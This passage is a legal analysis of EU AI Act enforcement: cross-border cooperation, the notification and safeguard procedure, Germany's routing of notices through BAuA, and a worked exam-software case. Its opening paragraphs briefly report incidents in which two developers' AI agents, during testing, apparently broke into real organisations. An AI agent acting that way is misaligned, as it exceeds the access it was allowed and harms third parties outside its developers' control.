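On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. On 6 December, Stanciuc still described the investigations as planned.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is on the market. The argument is strongest for a model the company had not yet released. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission much, because the companies had not intended to test their agents on real organisations.

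Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development, not only from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This reading is fairly convincing if the model was already on the EU market, but less so otherwise. The EU courts may eventually have to decide.

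Published accounts of the inquiries do not appear to mention any German authority, which is unsurprising because the Bundesnetzagentur has no power to investigate either developer over these incidents. The Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. If a German organisation had been affected, the agency could pass information to the AI Office and ask it to act, while German police and prosecutors would handle the break-in as a possible crime.

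## How a case that crosses borders is handled

A company that sells an AI system in Germany can usually sell it in the other 26 member states too, but an order from the Bundesnetzagentur applies only to the German market. EU law offers three ways around this limit. Authorities can help each other with individual investigations (mutual assistance) or examine a type of system together (joint investigations). They can also notify other countries of a national measure, which may lead to restrictions throughout the EU (the notification and safeguard procedure). Only this last procedure can end in a decision that binds every member state.

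### Mutual assistance

Article 74 of the AI Act extends the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI systems. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the article with this year's amendments.

Under Article 22 of the general regulation, an authority that has tried and failed to get information can send a reasoned request to its counterpart in a country that can compel the information's release. For example, if a German company refused to give test records to the French authority, that authority could ask the Bundesnetzagentur, which would have to investigate and hand over whatever it considered relevant within 30 days. The Bundesnetzagentur could refuse if the French authority had not shown why it needed the records, or if the request would substantially impair the agency's own work.

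Under Article 23, if ending a breach requires a measure in another country, an authority can ask its counterpart there to take that measure. The counterpart must do so without delay unless it has grounds to refuse. The authorities can deal with each other directly or through their countries' "single liaison offices", which predate the AI Act and are separate from its single points of contact.

The Bundesnetzagentur will probably need such help often. It can demand documents and training data directly from a foreign provider of a high-risk system, but it cannot send its own inspectors to the provider's offices abroad.

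### Joint investigations

Article 74(11) allows national authorities and the Commission to propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states. The AI Office helps to coordinate these investigations. Because the provision covers categories of systems, it is better suited to checking several competing recruitment tools than to a dispute with one company.

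Article 74(11) does not oblige an authority to join a joint investigation or provide for a joint decision at the end. If the Bundesnetzagentur and the Austrian authority found the same defect, each would still have to issue its own order. These investigations also cannot begin until the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, authorities that wanted to examine a banned practice together could probably rely on Article 9 of the general regulation, which allows joint activities for all kinds of products.

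### From a national order to an EU-wide restriction

The notification and safeguard procedure is in Articles 79 to 81. The Digital Omnibus did not change it: the amending regulation, in the version published by the Council of the EU (2026), moves from Article 77 straight to Article 95. The procedure has six steps:

1. An authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If fundamental rights are at risk, it must involve the bodies that protect them, such as equality authorities.
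2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline. The company must take corrective action wherever in the EU it has sold the system.
3. If the problem extends beyond its own country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states of its findings and its order.
4. If the company does not do enough in time, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system on its own market. It then sends a second notice, which describes the breach, the risk and the company's arguments.
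5. The other authorities and the Commission can object to the measure.
6. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the authority and the company and decides whether the measure is justified.

The time limits depend on the type of case. Article 82 contains a separate procedure for high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still pose a risk.

| Stage | Most breaches | Banned practices | Compliant but risky systems |
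|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the company to act | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days | The authority decides |
| Time for objections | Three months after receipt of the second notice | 30 days after receipt | No objection stage |
| Commission decision | Within six months of the second notice, if contested | Within 60 days, if contested | In every case, with no fixed limit |

If nobody objects in time, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures on their own markets. A German ban would not itself apply in Austria, but the Austrian authority would have to act on Germany's conclusions, even if it had ignored the notice.

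If the Commission finds a contested measure justified, all member states must restrict the system, for instance by having it withdrawn. Otherwise, the country that took the measure must lift it. If the fault lies in a harmonised technical standard that the company followed, the Commission must also open the EU procedure for challenging that standard.

The Commission's six months run from the second notice, so an objection on the last possible day leaves the Commission about three months. Article 81 does not specify what happens if the Commission misses the deadline. Presumably the provisional measure would stay in force in the country that took it, and other countries would not yet have to adopt it.

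The shorter limits already matter because the bans are in force. Suppose the Spanish authority bans an app, built on another company's model, that generates nude images of real people without their consent. If the German authorities received the second notice on 7 December 2026, they would have until 6 January 2027 to object. If neither a country nor the Commission objected, the Bundesnetzagentur would then have to act against the app in Germany. If either did, the Commission would have to decide by 5 February.

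### Misclassified systems and compliant systems that pose a risk

A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules for a system with a purpose listed in Annex III by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. If an authority suspects that this conclusion is wrong, Article 80 requires it to check the classification. It can then order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and set a deadline, which is not subject to the limit of 15 working days. If the system is in use outside the authority's country, the authority must also inform the other member states. If the provider does not comply, the case continues with provisional measures and possible objections, as under Article 79. The provider also faces a fine, particularly if it misclassified the system to get around the rules.

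Article 82 covers AI systems that meet every requirement of the Act but still pose a risk. For example, a system that ranks emergency calls might send ambulances too late because callers in one region describe their symptoms differently. The authority must consult the bodies that protect fundamental rights and then require the company to remove the risk. The member state must immediately inform the other member states and the Commission.

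The Commission reviews every such measure, even if no country objects, and can propose a different one. Article 82 does not repeat the duty of all member states to restrict the system, so a measure's effect in other countries is less certain. This cautious approach is reasonable because the company has not broken any rule.

If an EU product law listed in Section A of Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, already has an equivalent safeguard procedure, authorities use that procedure for the product's AI instead of the one in the AI Act.

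### Why German notices go through BAuA

§ 7 of the KI-MIG, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, requires German authorities to send several kinds of notice through BAuA, the occupational safety institute, rather than through the Bundesnetzagentur as single point of contact. The rule covers both notices under Article 79, German objections to another country's measure, notices about compliant systems that pose a risk, and Germany's reports on how it has carried out a Commission decision.

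In its memorandum, the Bundesregierung described BAuA as the "national node" for such notices. It chose BAuA for efficiency, because the institute already sends similar notices under many other EU laws. It estimated that the task, including BAuA's five extra posts, would cost €994,649 a year from 2027, of which €773,052 was for staff. It expected the work to take 8,000 hours a year, almost three times as many as the work of the contact point at the Bundesnetzagentur. The states would spend another €693,443 a year on preparing notices, mainly on outside experts in product safety.

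These figures suggest that the government expected a steady flow of cases. The estimate provides no extra money for BAuA until 2027, although § 7 took effect in July 2026.

The main advantage of the arrangement is that one experienced office handles all of Germany's notices, whether they concern a lift or a chatbot. State authorities in particular may already know the procedure from other products. BAuA also supports the supervision of AI in lifts, pressure equipment, protective equipment and machinery, so it can contribute its own knowledge of these products.

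For software such as recruitment tools, sending notices through BAuA adds a step without obviously adding expertise. A delay in sending notice of a German ban postpones the EU-wide effect without costing Germany any rights, but a delay in sending a German objection may mean missing the deadline. This is a real risk for banned practices, where the Bundesnetzagentur has only 30 days to study another country's file, form a view and get its objection to the Commission. § 7 requires the competent authority to act without delay but sets no deadline for BAuA.

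There are also some loose ends:

- § 7 does not mention the first notice about a misclassified system under Article 80. That notice probably goes through the Bundesnetzagentur under the general rule in § 6, while a later notice about provisional measures in the same case would go through BAuA.
- BaFin can bypass the Bundesnetzagentur for other reports if there are legal reasons, but § 7 contains no such exception for notices through BAuA.
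- § 7 does not require BAuA to send the Bundesnetzagentur a copy. The agency responsible for coordinating German supervision might therefore learn of another authority's notice only because that authority told it.

Critics of the KI-MIG have focused on other issues. On balance, the choice of BAuA is defensible if it forwards notices within a day or two and the Bundesnetzagentur sees all of them. Neither condition would require a change in the law.

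### Confidential information

The files in these cases can contain source code, training data and personal data. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act, which would include BAuA, to protect trade secrets, investigations and security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78(4) preserves their duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so they cannot cite confidentiality to avoid warning other countries.

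Stricter rules apply to high-risk systems used by police, border, immigration and asylum authorities. An authority must consult both the body that uses the system and the authority that supplied the information before disclosing anything it received in confidence, if disclosure would endanger public or national security. Sensitive operational data is not exchanged. If the police developed the system themselves, the technical documentation remains on their premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may see it. A notice about faulty facial recognition software at the German border might therefore describe the fault but give little detail of how the police use the software.

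Within Germany, § 9 of the KI-MIG allows the authorities to share personal data and business secrets if this is absolutely necessary for their work. Its specific rule on sharing with foreign bodies covers only facts learned by BaFin. These may be shared only if the recipient's staff are bound by Article 78 or a comparable duty of secrecy, and the recipient must be told to use them only for the purpose for which it received them. When the Bundesnetzagentur shares its own findings, Article 78 applies directly.

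The difference should matter little inside the EU, where Article 78 binds every market surveillance authority to confidentiality. Under the same article, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only if they have an adequate confidentiality arrangement with it.

### An exam-scoring program from the Netherlands

Suppose a Dutch company sells software that uses another firm's language model to score written exams. Private training centres in Germany use it, as do schools in the Netherlands, Austria and Poland. The company launched it in early 2028, so the high-risk rules apply. In April 2028, trainees complain to the Bundesnetzagentur that the software gives low marks to correct answers by people whose first language is not German.

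The Bundesnetzagentur is responsible because the training centres are private and no special rule applies. It would probably involve the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, since the complaint concerns equal treatment. The Bundesnetzagentur asks the company for its documentation and test data. If the company withholds some of the data, the Bundesnetzagentur can ask the Dutch authority for help and should have an answer within 30 days.

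The agency concludes that the company did not properly test the software on non-native speakers' answers. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before issuing an order. On 4 September 2028 it orders the company to correct the software by 25 September, the latest deadline it can set. BAuA sends the first notice to the Commission and the other member states.

Three weeks is very little time to retrain and retest such software. The company could take it off the market while working on a solution, but in this example it disputes the finding and keeps selling the software. On 9 October the Bundesnetzagentur provisionally bans the software in Germany, and BAuA sends the second notice the same day.

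The company could challenge the ban in Germany. Under the ordinary rules of German administrative law, a challenge would put the ban on hold unless the Bundesnetzagentur ordered immediate enforcement. § 11 of the KI-MIG makes exceptions to this rule for BaFin's decisions and for certain radio and medical products, but not for the Bundesnetzagentur's decisions in a case like this.

The other countries have until 9 January 2029 to object. The Austrian authority finds the same problem in German-language exams and bans the software too. On 18 December the Dutch authority objects, because its own tests on Dutch exams showed no significant difference between native and non-native speakers.

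The Commission now has to consult both the Bundesnetzagentur and the company and decide by 9 April 2029, about a year after the first complaints. It could seek technical advice from one of the EU testing support structures that Article 84 requires it to designate.

If the Commission finds the Bundesnetzagentur's ban justified, every member state, including the Netherlands, must restrict the software. The measures have to be "appropriate", so the Dutch authority might argue that it only has to restrict the German-language version. If the Commission finds the ban unjustified, the Bundesnetzagentur must lift it and inform the Commission through BAuA.

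### The same program in a state school

If the only German user were a state school in Saxony, the Bundesnetzagentur would forward the complaint to the authority responsible under Saxon law, which would supervise the school's use of the software.

Before taking measures against the school, the Saxon authority would have to inform the school's supervisory body and, unless the matter was urgent, let that body comment. The Bundesregierung had intended to exempt state bodies from this requirement, but § 9(3) as enacted expressly covers them. The authority could then order the school to stop using the software.

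It is less clear who would order the Dutch company to correct the software. Read literally, § 2(6) gives the state authority the whole case when a state body uses a system. But the government justified that rule by arguing that a federal authority may not supervise state bodies, which is no reason to remove a private company from the Bundesnetzagentur's supervision. If private training centres also used the software, the agency would almost certainly remain responsible for the company.

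On the literal reading, the Saxon authority would impose the provisional ban and notify the other countries through BAuA. If the Dutch authority objected, Article 81 would require the Commission to consult the authority that had taken the measure. The Saxon authority, rather than the Bundesnetzagentur, would then have to defend the German ban to the Commission.
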